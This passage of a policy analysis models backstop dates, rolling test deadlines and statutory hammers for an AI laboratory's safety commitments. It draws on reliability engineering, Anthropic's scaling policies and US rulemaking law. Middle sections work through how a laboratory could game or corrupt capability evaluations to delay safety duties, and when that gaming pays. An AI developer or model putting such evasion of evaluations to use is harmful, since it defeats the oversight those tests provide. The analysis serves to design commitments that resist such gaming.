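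With *q* = 0.8 and the best date, the duty starts an average of 1.8 years early and 0.2 years late, where each average covers all futures and counts those without that error as zero. A drafter who follows the formula therefore accepts a great deal of early duty. The expected cost is 2.6*a*, compared with 3.6*a* for the best date alone. With the trigger alone, the expected cost has no upper limit, because the duty never starts in a fifth of futures.

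Any date between 1.6 and 5 years after signing has an expected cost at most 12% above that of the best date, so negotiators need not fight over a few months. But a ten-year date has an expected cost of 5.4*a*, which is more than the 4*a* for starting the duty on the day of signing.

The choice of date also depends on whose losses count. The laboratory bears most of *a*, while much of *b* falls on other people. If the laboratory weighed a late year no more heavily than an early one, it would choose a date 7.2 years away, with the same trigger and forecast. Two parties who agree on the facts about AI can therefore want dates four years apart.

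### Which assumptions matter

*The forecast.* Under a constant arrival rate, the best date is inversely proportional to the rate. If the average wait for the capability were one year instead of four, the best date for *q* = 0.8 would fall from 3.2 years to about ten months. This is a serious matter for the laboratory because Anthropic's index, at its recent pace, would reach one half within months. The best dates also depend on the shape of the forecast. If the average wait is still four years, but the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time between year two and year six, the best dates for the four values of *q* run from 2.8 to 4.9 years instead of 0.9 to 5.0. Confidence that the capability won't arrive in the next two years makes very early dates pointless, even for people who distrust the trigger entirely.

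The worked example assumes that if the trigger misses the capability's arrival, it never fires. But a disputed trigger may eventually fire, as in the table of five cases. If every arrival sets off the trigger after a random delay that averages two years (again with a constant rate), the best date is at 1.2 years. With an average delay of one year, it is at 1.8 years. If the average delay is below 0.8 years, it is best to have no date at all. The probability that the capability has arrived unnoticed then never reaches 20%, because old arrivals are detected as fast as new ones occur. The case for a date is therefore strongest when the trigger could stall for years or permanently. Someone who expects every dispute to end within a few months has a reasonable argument against setting a date.

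The example assumes that the trigger never gives false alarms. If false alarms occur at random, equally often before and after the capability arrives, they cause some early starts but don't change the best date, because they don't affect what the drafter can infer from a trigger that hasn't fired. If false alarms became more frequent as the capability approached, a trigger that hadn't fired would be stronger evidence that the capability wasn't near, and the best date would be later.

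Counting damage of *b* for each late year assumes that harm builds up gradually. If each further year of delay is worse than the last, the date should be earlier. If instead all the damage happens at the moment the capability arrives without safeguards, starting after that prevents nothing, and under a constant arrival rate the best date is either the day of signing or never. With *q* = 0.8, the best date is the day of signing if the damage would exceed the cost of 20 years of early duty. Otherwise, the trigger alone is better. An intermediate date makes sense when late safety work is still worth doing, or when the danger is expected to rise at a particular time.

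So far we have assumed that the duty is needed only from *C*, when the capability arrives, which leaves no time for the safety research. If the laboratory needs a lead of six months, the best date for *q* = 0.8 falls from 3.2 years after signing to 1.7. If it needs about 11 months or more, the best date is the day of signing, however good the trigger, because there is a 20% chance that the capability will arrive within that time. If Gan's estimate of at least 17 months of research is roughly right, a three-year date is too late on these numbers. One remedy is a buffer like Karnofsky's, which lets the trigger fire before the dangerous capability arrives.

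The formula sets the date *D* on the day of signing, and the only later evidence it uses is that the trigger has not fired. If early and late errors count equally, the duty must start when the probability that the capability has arrived reaches one half. Karatzas (2003), in *A note on Bayesian detection of change-points with an expected miss criterion*, studied an observer who has the same equal weighting and also faces a constant arrival rate, but who watches a noisy signal continuously. The best threshold for that observer is always above one half, because a noisy signal can reverse. An observer at 55% may be at 40% next week, so waiting has some value, whereas in the worked example the probability only rises while the trigger has not fired. Parties who could revise the date as evidence came in would therefore have reason to wait somewhat longer, provided that they trusted each other with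 the revision.

### The same minimum in life tests

Statisticians have worked with min(*M*, *D*) for more than seventy years, in tests of how long manufactured items last. An engineer testing *n* electron tubes can stop at a set time (Type-I censoring) or after a set number of failures (Type-II censoring). Stopping at a set time may leave too few failures to learn from, and waiting for a set number may take very long. In *Truncated Life Tests in the Exponential Case* (1954), Epstein analysed a test that ends at the *r*th failure or at a preset time, whichever comes first. This design is now known as hybrid censoring, and Balakrishnan and Kundu review its large literature and many later variants in *Hybrid censoring* (2013). Its attraction, according to *On the method of pivoting the CDF for exact confidence intervals* (2014), is that an experimenter satisfied with *r* failures may stop before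 the time is up.

The later-of rule came much later, when *Exact Likelihood Inference Based on Type-I and Type-II Hybrid Censored Samples* (Childs, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2003) proposed ending the test at the *r*th failure or the preset time, whichever comes *last*. The rule was meant for an experimenter who must see at least *r* failures and has already paid for the test facility until the preset time. The paper compared the two designs for items with exponentially distributed lifetimes, like the arrival times in the worked example. With ten items on test, a target of eight failures and a limit of half an average lifetime, the earlier-of design yields 3.9 failures on average and runs for 0.5 average lifetimes. The later-of design yields 8.0 failures on average but runs for 1.43 average lifetimes, nearly three times as long.

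The earlier-of test is guaranteed to end by a set time, but people may have learned little by then. The later-of test guarantees how much they will learn but not when it will end. A backstop date works like the earlier-of test, in that the laboratory's duty will begin by year three, possibly without any evidence.

Epstein's test, however, treats the two endings differently. If the *r*th failure comes first, the engineer rejects the hypothesis that the items last as long as they should. If time runs out first, he accepts it, so reaching the time limit counts in the manufacturer's favour. In the laboratory's promise, the duty starts either way, and reaching the three-year limit does not release the laboratory from it. The parties to the promise add the date because they do not fully trust their count of AI-led projects, whereas Epstein's engineer can trust his count of broken tubes.

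Childs and colleagues also warn against forgetting which condition ended a test. They use data from a test of ten items that stopped at its preset time limit, after six items had failed. If an analyst had planned for eight failures but treated the data as though the sixth failure had ended the test, the reported 95% confidence bound would really be a 98% bound. A similar mistake is possible with safety commitments. If the laboratory's duty begins in year three because the date has arrived, that start is not evidence that AI systems lead half of its projects. Anyone who later uses the start times of such duties to study how fast AI advanced needs a record of whether the trigger or the date started each one.

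### Maintenance schedules

Maintenance engineers face a problem closer to the laboratory's, because they too must decide when to act on something they can measure only imperfectly. *Optimization problems of replacement first or last in reliability theory* (Zhao and Nakagawa, 2012) compares two policies for replacing a part before it fails. Under "replacement first", the conventional policy, the engineer replaces the part after a set operating time or at the end of a working cycle of random length, whichever comes first. Under "replacement last", the engineer waits for both, which keeps the part in use longer and avoids unnecessary replacements. Which policy is better depends on the ratios between the costs of replacement and on how long working cycles last, much as the choice between the four timing rules depends on *a* and *b*. The paper ends by applying the policies to electronic systems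 on naval ships, in battle and outside it.

In British aviation law, the Civil Aviation Authority's *ML.A.302 Aircraft maintenance programme* sets a minimum programme under which aeroplanes, touring motor gliders and balloons need an inspection every year or every 100 flight hours, whichever comes first. Ordinary sailplanes need one every year, regardless of hours flown. The rule allows a tolerance of one month or ten hours and counts the next interval from the day of the inspection. An owner who uses the full month every time therefore inspects every 13 months and misses one inspection over 13 years. One extra month hardly matters, but a similar tolerance in a commitment with repeated dates would let the whole schedule drift.

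Aircraft maintenance uses the calendar differently, though, because metal corrodes and seals harden whether or not the aircraft flies. The yearly limit accounts for this second kind of wear, which flight hours don't measure. The third anniversary of the laboratory's promise isn't a measure of its AI systems and is there only in case the trigger fails.

Research on faulty inspections offers a better parallel. Berrade, Cavalcante and Scarf, in *Maintenance scheduling of a protection system subject to imperfect inspection and replacement*, model a protection system whose inspectors sometimes report nonexistent faults and sometimes miss real ones. Herge, Proschan and Sethuraman (1986), in *Optimal Replacement Age in an Imperfect Inspection Model*, had already combined imperfect inspection with replacement at a set age. In *A hybrid inspection-replacement policy for multi-stage degradation*, the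 engineer replaces equipment when an inspection reports a defect, when its wear reaches a threshold, or when it reaches a certain age. The age limit is meant to reduce the uncertainty that inspection errors cause, and a backstop date would do the same for errors in measuring a model's capabilities.

Engineers also act on the probability of a hidden failure, as the parties would under the formula for the best date. *Maintenance optimization of a two-component system with mixed observability* (2026) deals with a machine that has one component whose wear is visible and another whose failure is hidden. The best policy replaces both once the probability of the hidden failure passes a boundary, and the boundary falls as the visible component wears. When wear in one component did not hasten failure in the other, it was best to wait for a higher probability before replacing both. The boundary of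 *a*/(*a* + *b*) is simpler because it stays fixed whatever else the parties observe. A more elaborate promise could require less certainty about AI-led projects once other signs of rapid progress had appeared, but it would give the parties more terms to dispute.

### Machine parts do not game their gauges

All these models treat measurement errors as accidents, such as an inspector missing a crack. The laboratory, however, gains from a late trigger and controls much of the measurement. The worked example treats *q* as a fixed property of the trigger, but in practice it depends partly on how the laboratory behaves after signing, and knowing the date can influence that behaviour.

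Engineers can also estimate a gauge's error rate from the records of many similar parts. But each AI capability arrives only once, and the next one will need a different test. Nobody has a series of past triggers from which to calculate *q*, so the parties have to guess it.

Overestimating *q* does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the parties assume *q* = 0.9 and choose five years, but the laboratory games the test and the true figure is 0.5. Their expected loss is 2.2*a* higher than with the right date. If they assume 0.5 and choose 1.6 years, but the laboratory does not game the test and the true figure is 0.9, the mistake adds only 0.8*a*. Parties who consider the two values equally likely should use the average, 0.7, because the expected loss changes in proportion to *q*. That gives a date of 2.4 years, nearly a year earlier than the midpoint between 1.6 and 5.0.

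## What a backstop date does to the incentive to game evaluations

A laboratory can delay the duty by gaming its trigger, whether by testing weakly, testing late or narrowing a definition. Let *g* be the value to the laboratory of each year of delay, mostly the capability research it gets to keep. Gaming also brings a direct loss *k*, such as the effort of arranging tests and records to suit. Outsiders discover the gaming with probability *p* (not the same *p* as in the formula for the best date), in which case the laboratory loses *F* in fines, contracts or reputation. The expected loss from gaming is therefore *k* + *pF*.

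Under a trigger alone, a delay of *L* years is worth *gL*, and nothing limits *L*. A laboratory that can keep the trigger silent for long enough comes out ahead whatever the penalty. A backstop date changes this, because gaming cannot delay the duty beyond *D*. If the capability arrives at *C*, the gain is at most *g*(*D* − *C*), and gaming pays only if

*D* − *C* > (*k* + *pF*)/*g*.

The right-hand side is the break-even delay, the number of years the laboratory must gain to cover the expected cost of gaming. Suppose, using invented figures, that a year of delay is worth $100 million, gaming costs $50 million, and there is a 20% chance of a further $500 million loss. The expected cost is $150 million, so the break-even delay is 1.5 years. If the backstop date is three years away, gaming is profitable only if the capability arrives in the first 18 months. If it arrives at the end of the first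 year, gaming gains two years of delay and leaves the laboratory $50 million better off on average. If it arrives at the end of the second, gaming gains one year and leaves the laboratory $50 million worse off on average.

A backstop date also makes gaming harder to catch, because it shortens the time outsiders have to discover it. If they have a 10% chance of discovering the gaming for each year it lasts, instead of 20% overall, the break-even delay falls to one year, and gaming is worthwhile if the capability arrives in the first two years.

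### Fast progress weakens the protection

The inequality implies that the date protects least when progress is fastest, because gaming is worthwhile when the capability arrives early. Assuming a constant arrival rate, as in the earlier worked example, the chance that the capability arrives within 18 months is 31% if the average wait is four years, 53% if it is two years, and 78% if it is one year.

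The pace of AI progress can change after the parties sign. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, three years would bring as much progress as 5.7 years did before. Parties who chose a three-year backstop based on the old pace would need a backstop date about 19 months after signing to allow the same amount of progress.

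Delay may also become more valuable as AI systems do more of the research, because the labour the laboratory must divert would then be more productive. If *g* doubled to $200 million a year and the other figures stayed the same, gaming would be profitable if the capability arrived in the first 27 months.

The parties can remove the incentive by setting the date no later than the break-even delay, here 18 months after signing. Or they can keep the three-year date and raise the expected cost of gaming to $300 million, either by increasing the penalty to $1.25 billion while the chance of discovery stays at 20%, or by increasing that chance to 50% while the penalty stays the same.

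Existing law imposes no penalty on that scale. Gallagher points out that California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. In the example, one such fine would lengthen the break-even delay by less than four days, even if discovery were certain. The law may not cover the promise at all. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53 and left its more detailed scaling policy voluntary. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company acknowledges that falling short of the voluntary safety goals it now publishes would "reflect poorly" on it. Most of *F* therefore has to come from customers, employees and investors.

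A laboratory that responds to incentives also changes the best date. Consider a trigger that would catch nine arrivals in ten if nobody interfered. Its best date was five years after signing, with an expected cost of 2.0*a*, where *a* is the harm from each year of early duty and a late year is four times as bad. Now suppose the laboratory knows when the capability arrives, games the trigger whenever that pays, and keeps it silent until the date:

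| Date | Expected cost without gaming | Expected cost with gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 2.8*a* | 2.8*a* |
| 3 years | 2.2*a* | 4.8*a* |
| 5 years | 2.0*a* | 9.4*a* |

The best date is now 18 months, which is the break-even delay. With gaming, the three-year date is worse than starting the duty on the day of signing, which costs 4*a*. The 18-month date will look too strict in hindsight because the laboratory will not have gamed its evaluations under it. Choosing a later date for that reason would restore the incentive to game them.

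### Why the parties have more reason to settle

If a commitment has only a capability trigger and the parties cannot agree whether it has been met, the duty does not start. The laboratory prefers that outcome, so it has little reason to compromise. If the commitment also has a backstop date that nobody can move, the most the laboratory can gain from a dispute is a delay until that date.

Suppose a dispute begins one year before the backstop date, so the duty starts in month 12 if the two sides never agree. Arguing until then would be as bad for the laboratory as two more months of duty, and as bad for its critics as two fewer. The laboratory would therefore accept a start as early as month 10, and its critics would accept any start up to month 12. Both sides gain from settling, but the settlement falls close to the date, and the simplest one is to stop arguing and wait.

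An arbiter would lead the two sides to agree on an earlier start. If the arbiter could rule at once, and was equally likely to order an immediate start or a start on the backstop date, the average start would be month 6. Both sides would accept any start between months 4 and 8. The backstop date gives them a reason to settle, but how early a start they agree on depends on whether anyone has the power to rule against the laboratory.

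Disputes can also end without a backstop date. On 5 November 2026, METR published its doubts about Anthropic's verdict on its own mid-July models. ETV Bharat reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, promised the same day that the company would report within weeks on where it stood against its scaling policy. By 19 November, Anthropic had activated part of that policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. If that part concerns automated research, the company responded about four months after the July models, which favours the view that a backstop date adds little where disputes end within months. But Anthropic had invited METR in and was about to list its shares, so it had unusual reasons to answer.

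### Waiting for the date

If the promise doesn't require tests, the laboratory doesn't need to game them. It can leave them undone and wait for year three, so the earlier-of rule works just like a date alone. Waiting takes no effort or expense and carries no risk of discovery, so the break-even delay is zero and the laboratory gains by waiting whenever a capability arrives before the date.

That is a poor reason to drop the date, because under a trigger alone the same laboratory could put off the duty indefinitely. The objection is more serious if critics stop checking the trigger because they know the duty will start in year three anyway. If *p* falls to zero in the example, the break-even delay shrinks from 18 months to six, and the laboratory gains from gaming if the capability arrives in the first 30 months.

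A company can evidently slow its work without a trigger or a date to compel it. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed early training of its next model by six weeks and used the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" but said no particular safety risk had prompted the postponement. However, Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, and a binding promise matters most when a laboratory would rather not act.

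### Clocks on the tests

The way to prevent tests from going undone is to set a time limit on the tests themselves. Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in September 2023, set a three-month interval for testing. Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's published history that it finished one round of tests three days late. It explained that the extra days had allowed better elicitation, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

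Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements, whichever came first. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic measured the fine-tuning and other improvements in calendar time because it could not measure their effect precisely, which is also the reason for a backstop date. If an assessment could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

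Anthropic replaced these rules when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report gives evaluation results for each model it covers and discusses whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Because the 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, the deadline doesn't limit how long the company can take to make it.

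The policy requires outside review if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report on it is heavily redacted, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies, asks for a review. Unless the trust asks, no outsider has to check whether a model has crossed the threshold until Anthropic says one has. Regular reporting also does not stop Anthropic from changing the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a new version of the automated-research threshold among the changes since the previous report.

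Scripps News reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future models. METR needs about that long for a single time-horizon measurement.

Other companies and lawmakers have chosen different intervals. In the table, the last five rows follow the texts that METR quoted in December 2025:

| Text | What calls for a new assessment or report | Longest gap by the calendar |
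|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first policy (superseded) | The calendar | Three months |
| Anthropic, Version 2.2 (superseded) | Fourfold effective compute | Six months of accumulated improvements |
| Anthropic, Version 3.4 | A much more capable public model, or a riskier internal one | Six months between Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind, Version 3.0 | First release, then new capabilities or a material gain in performance | None in the passage on timing |
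| Microsoft | Stages of training and deployment | Six months |
| Naver | Sixfold performance | Three months, as a goal |
| EU Code of Practice | Release, or serious damage to the case that the risks are acceptable | Six months, for the most capable models on the market |
| SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Three months for internal use, or another reasonable schedule |

Google DeepMind's rule depends on someone judging that a gain is material. The company's dispute with the Midas Project over Deep Think was about that judgment. A calendar limit would have eventually required a new assessment, whichever side was right.

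The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI ties the duties of companies that sign it to both events and dates. Signatories run lighter tests at points they define by time, computing power or stage of development. They also update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on the Code, requires a full assessment every six months unless the model has not changed since the last report, a more capable model will reach the market within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

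A six-month clock on marketed models does not cover the systems that matter most to the laboratory's promise. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are unreleased. SB 53 does cover internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. But the developer may specify another reasonable schedule, and the clause sets no schedule for making the assessments themselves.

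Under most of these provisions, a developer that misses a test is late with its paperwork but takes on no new safety duty. The coding company Magic went further in the policy METR quotes. If its models pass a set benchmark score before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, Magic will halt development until the tests are ready.

### A date that moves with each valid test

A rolling date is a backstop date counted from the last valid test instead of from the signing, so the duty starts when that test becomes too old. Under this rule, the laboratory would raise its safety share to 30% unless an independent test less than six months old showed that its AI systems led fewer than half of its research projects. Anthropic's Version 2.2 and Magic's policy are partial precedents, since both required the developer to act when it lacked the evidence that would excuse it.

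In the gaming example, a laboratory that stalled after the capability arrived would gain at most six months, worth $50 million. The expected cost of gaming is $150 million, so stalling would not pay, however early the capability arrived. A laboratory that refused further tests would avoid that cost, but it too would gain at most six months instead of three years.

The rolling date also does well in the five invented cases used earlier to compare the timing rules. Assume that testers can produce a valid result every six months until the capability arrives, and that the laboratory in the gamed case stalls without corrupting a test:

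| Rule | Total years late | Total years early |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 4.5 | 4 |
| Trigger or three-year date | 3 | 7 |
| Trigger or rolling date | At most 1 | 4 |
| Trigger, rolling date or three-year date | At most 1 | 7 |

The improvement in early years comes from cases where progress is slow. If the capability arrives in year six, a fixed date can still start the duty in year three, whereas a rolling date lets the laboratory postpone the duty as long as it can show that the capability is absent.

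The fixed date protects against corrupted tests, even though it seems unnecessary on these figures. Suppose the laboratory finds a way to bias the independent test, which costs $50 million once, and each biased test carries a 5% chance of the $500 million loss. The laboratory then gains $50 million from the delay each test brings, at an expected penalty of $25 million, so the scheme is profitable from the third test on. A rolling date alone would let the scheme continue indefinitely. A three-year date would make it unprofitable unless the capability arrived in the first two years. Whether this protection is worth three more years of early duty in the slow case depends on how much the parties trust the tester.

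They would therefore have to define a valid test carefully. Anthropic's Version 3.4 has usable criteria for independent reviewers, who need experience of how evaluations can mislead, no financial interest in the company, and income that does not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar developers. Secrecy is harder to handle. McCandlish conceded that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help competitors go faster. METR had secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. A promise could allow secret evidence on the same terms if the tester published its own verdict.

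The definition also needs a standard for elicitation. A laboratory will hurry its testers when a duty is about to start, and hurried tests tend to give low scores, which favour the laboratory. The opposite danger is that a strict rolling date starts the duty while careful testers are still finishing their work, as it would have during Anthropic's three-day overrun. A grace period of a few weeks would help. If the next six months ran from the original due date rather than the late test, the schedule would not drift as it can under the aviation rule.

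Sometimes no valid test will be available. The 2026 gap in METR's public chart lasted about six months, roughly as long as a test remains valid under the rolling date. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, because it had promised one for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

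Under a rolling date, such a gap in testing starts the duty, possibly years before the capability arrives. A laboratory that wants to avoid this has a reason to pay for harder tests, whereas with only a capability trigger it benefits when testers run out of tasks. The funding would have to leave the testers independent of the laboratory.

Six months is a long time at the recent pace. Anthropic's index of AI-led research went from almost nothing to about a quarter in that time, so a six-month-old test result could be badly out of date. The compute rule from Version 2.2 would help. If a result expired after six months or a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first, faster growth in effective compute would bring the next test forward.

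## Laws in which a missed deadline switches on a default

Under a rolling date, a laboratory that lets its tests lapse takes on a new duty. Congress has used a similar device, called a statutory hammer, on federal agencies that are slow to write rules. Congress orders an agency to issue a rule by a set date and writes into the law a default that takes effect if the agency misses the deadline. The default applies whatever the reason for the delay, so nobody has to prove the agency was at fault.

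The laboratory in the running example owes the same 30% whether the trigger or the date comes first. Under a hammer, a default takes effect if an agency misses its deadline for issuing a rule. The default usually differs from the agency's rule, so regulated firms have a stake in whether the agency finishes in time.

### What an ordinary deadline achieves

Most deadlines for agencies trigger no default when missed, and agencies usually miss them. The Congressional Research Service report *Agency Delay* summarises the research. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies met about 27% of their statutory deadlines for rulemakings from 1988 to 2003. The Government Accountability Office found that the Environmental Protection Agency had missed the deadline for 256 of 338 actions under the Clean Air Act.

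Gersen and O'Connell estimate that deadlines still speed up a rule by around 100 days on average; the average rulemaking takes 511 days. But Congress sets deadlines for only about 8% of rules, and it doesn't choose those at random, so the estimate may not hold for the rest.

When an agency misses a deadline, people harmed by the delay can sue. Some courts then automatically order the agency to act, while others first consider its reasons for the delay and its other work. If the plaintiff wins, the court sets a new deadline for issuing the rule but cannot dictate the rule's content. A default that takes effect when the agency misses its deadline, known as a hammer, usually makes the lawsuit unnecessary because it gives the agency a strong reason to finish, according to the Congressional Research Service.

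### Hazardous waste

Congress passed its main hazardous waste law in 1976, and EPA issued the first regulations under it in 1980. By 1983, many members of Congress had lost patience with the delays and with loopholes in the rules. Congress, in *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, therefore gave EPA a series of dates by which to decide how firms must treat each kind of waste before putting it in the ground. President Reagan signed the law on 8 November 1984, and the dates run from that day:

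| Wastes | Date | Default without an EPA rule or decision |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | No land disposal, except in deep wells |
| "California list", including liquids with cyanides or toxic metals | 8 July 1987 | No land disposal, except in deep wells |
| First third of the other listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | Landfills and surface ponds only under conditions |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Landfills and surface ponds only under conditions |
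| All remaining listed wastes | 8 May 1990 | No land disposal |
| Wastes listed after the law passed | Six months after listing | None |

The conditions for the first two thirds became known as the "soft hammer". A firm could still use a landfill or pond if the site met the new technical standards for liners and monitoring and the firm certified that it had looked for treatment capacity and found no practical alternative. On 8 May 1990, a complete ban on land disposal replaced the soft hammer for any waste that EPA had not dealt with.

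The ban threatened waste producers more than it threatened EPA, because land disposal was the cheapest method and by far the most common. Rosbe and Gulley (1984), in *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, observed that Congress had put the burden on industry to urge EPA to act in time. Companies that disliked regulation had benefited from EPA's delays before the law, but now they needed EPA to finish on time.

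The lawyers Rosbe and Gulley doubted that EPA could meet the dates, but it met both of its first two. The agency issued its rule on solvents and dioxins on 7 November 1986, one day before the ban took effect, and its California-list rule on 8 July 1987, the day of the deadline (EPA, *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes*, 1988).

EPA did not have rules for every waste by the deadline, though, and the defaults applied to the rest. The statutory ban remained in force for California-list liquids containing cyanides or metals. In 1989, EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes* imposed the soft hammer on some wastes from the second group. The soft hammer also kept certain high-arsenic residues from making veterinary drugs out of landfills, because EPA had set no treatment standard for them.

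For wastes that EPA listed after 1984, the law gave the agency six months from each listing to decide on land disposal. According to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, the agency missed those deadlines and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued. EPA agreed to a new schedule in a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. It issued the resulting rules, along with changes that a second lawsuit required, in four phases between 1991 and 1998.

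The text of the law confirms that missing these six-month deadlines triggered no default. The ban of May 1990 covers only wastes already on the list when the law passed, and the clause on new listings states no consequence for a missed date. The current regulation, in eCFR's *Schedule for Land Disposal Prohibition and Establishment of Treatment Standards*, repeats the six-month duty without adding a consequence.

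The hammers explain only part of the difference. Six months is about a third of the time an average rulemaking takes, whereas EPA had between two and five and a half years for the wastes with a default. The hammers may also have contributed to the missed deadlines, since an agency short of staff will work first on the rules whose absence triggers a default.

### Food labels

In the *Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990*, Congress ordered an overhaul of food labels. It gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 12 months to propose regulations and 24 months to issue final ones. If the FDA missed the second deadline, its proposed regulations would become final by default.

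Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, examined how the FDA wrote the rules under this pressure. She concluded that the hammer pushed the agency towards settling the main issues and gave it considerably more leverage over food companies and other parts of the executive branch. Opponents could no longer prevent a rule by stalling, because the proposals would take effect as they stood if the deadline passed.

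Her evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service, includes the labelling rules' place at or near the top of the FDA's agenda and the fact that the agency, which habitually missed deadlines, "substantially" met this one. But she also found that in the rush the FDA neglected other duties, left decisions to lower-level staff, and arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions. The Mercatus Center's *Retrospective Analysis of the Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act* describes similar haste among the FDA's economists, who had a year to assess what became 21 regulations and decided to cover all of them in a single analysis.

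The FDA missed the deadline. The 24 months ended on Sunday 8 November 1992 without final rules, so the proposals automatically became final under the law. The delay was caused by a dispute with the Agriculture Department, which regulates meat and opposed the FDA's plan for labels to show how much fat belongs in a daily diet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Label Rules Take Effect as Dietary Fat Dispute Is Unsettled*.

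The two sides kept negotiating after the default took effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush to Seek to End Feud Over Food Labeling Rules* reports that President Bush called in both cabinet secretaries, and by early December he had settled the dispute. On 6 January 1993, 59 days after the deadline, the FDA published final rules based on more than 40,000 public comments and revoked the default before any manufacturer had to comply with it. The FDA's *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993) claims that the provision imposing the default "has fully achieved its important purpose" by forcing a prompt resolution.

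The timing supports the FDA's account, though the agency is not a neutral judge of its own punctuality. The final rules came about 13 months after the main proposals, when the agency took around 24 months on average to finalise a rule. It is less clear how much of that speed came from the hammer. The FDA had begun its own campaign to reform food labels before Congress acted, and Magill studied a single law at an agency that wanted to succeed. A hammer might have less effect on an agency whose leaders would rather not regulate.

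Such leaders would also have found a gap in this law. The default was the FDA's own proposals, so there would have been no default if the FDA had proposed nothing. The law set no automatic consequence for missing the 12-month deadline for proposals, and the FDA published the first of them 19 days late. The default may also have suited the Agriculture Department, since the year-old proposals lacked refinements that health officials wanted. If so, the department had little reason to compromise before the default was due to take effect.

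### Failing banks

American banking law combines a measured trigger with a deadline. In 1991, after a wave of bank and thrift failures, Congress introduced prompt corrective action, which imposes more obligations on a bank as its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) falls past set thresholds. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, it is critically undercapitalised. Its regulator then has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, unless the regulator and the federal deposit insurer agree that another course would be better.

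Congress had good reason to limit the regulator's discretion. A regulator that hopes a bank will recover can always find a reason to wait another quarter, and the bank's losses may grow while it waits. The 90-day deadline requires the regulator to justify waiting.

The capital thresholds triggered action late. In 2011, GAO reviewed how the system had performed in the financial crisis and found that every bank that went through it because of falling capital and then failed had caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of assets, those losses were comparable to the losses from failed banks that had not gone through the system. GAO explained that capital lags behind other signs of trouble because bad loans and poor management do damage before it appears in the accounts. Regulators could have acted earlier on those other signs but did not do so consistently.

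Under the 90-day rule, the latest start is *M* plus 90 days, where *M* is when the trigger fires. If the trigger fires two years late, the default can start two years and three months after the trigger should have fired. The rule limits delay only after the trigger fires, so it doesn't fix a bad trigger. Anthropic's 30-day limit for publishing an analysis has the same weakness, which a backstop date counted from signing avoids.

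Banking has no such date because nobody would close a healthy bank after three years just in case a capital measure had missed a problem. A backstop date suits duties that do tolerable harm when they start early, such as extra safety research, but not ones as drastic as closing the firm.

### Defaults, lawsuits and rewards

Lipton argues in the 2026 essay *Statutory Hammers* that hammers now matter less for hurrying agencies than for protecting their rules from lawsuits. If a court strikes down an ordinary rule, the usual result is no rule, so an industry that dislikes regulation has little to lose by suing. But if a strict default would replace the rule, suing could leave the industry worse off.

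His evidence comes from two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform of 2010. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict lending standards into the law, many of which would take effect automatically if the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not issue rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders responded with data and detailed arguments, and the bureau changed its limits on fees for small loans. Nobody sued, and mortgage trade groups later urged the Supreme Court to preserve the rules.

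Congress set no default for the fees that merchants pay on debit card purchases. Dodd-Frank required only that they be "reasonable and proportional" to cost and left the number to the Federal Reserve. The Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction and settled in 2011 on 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase. One lawsuit against the cap failed in 2014, but in a second, a federal court in North Dakota struck it down in 2025, and the case is on appeal. Dodd-Frank also told regulators to write rules on executive pay within nine months, again without a default, and they have never finalised any.

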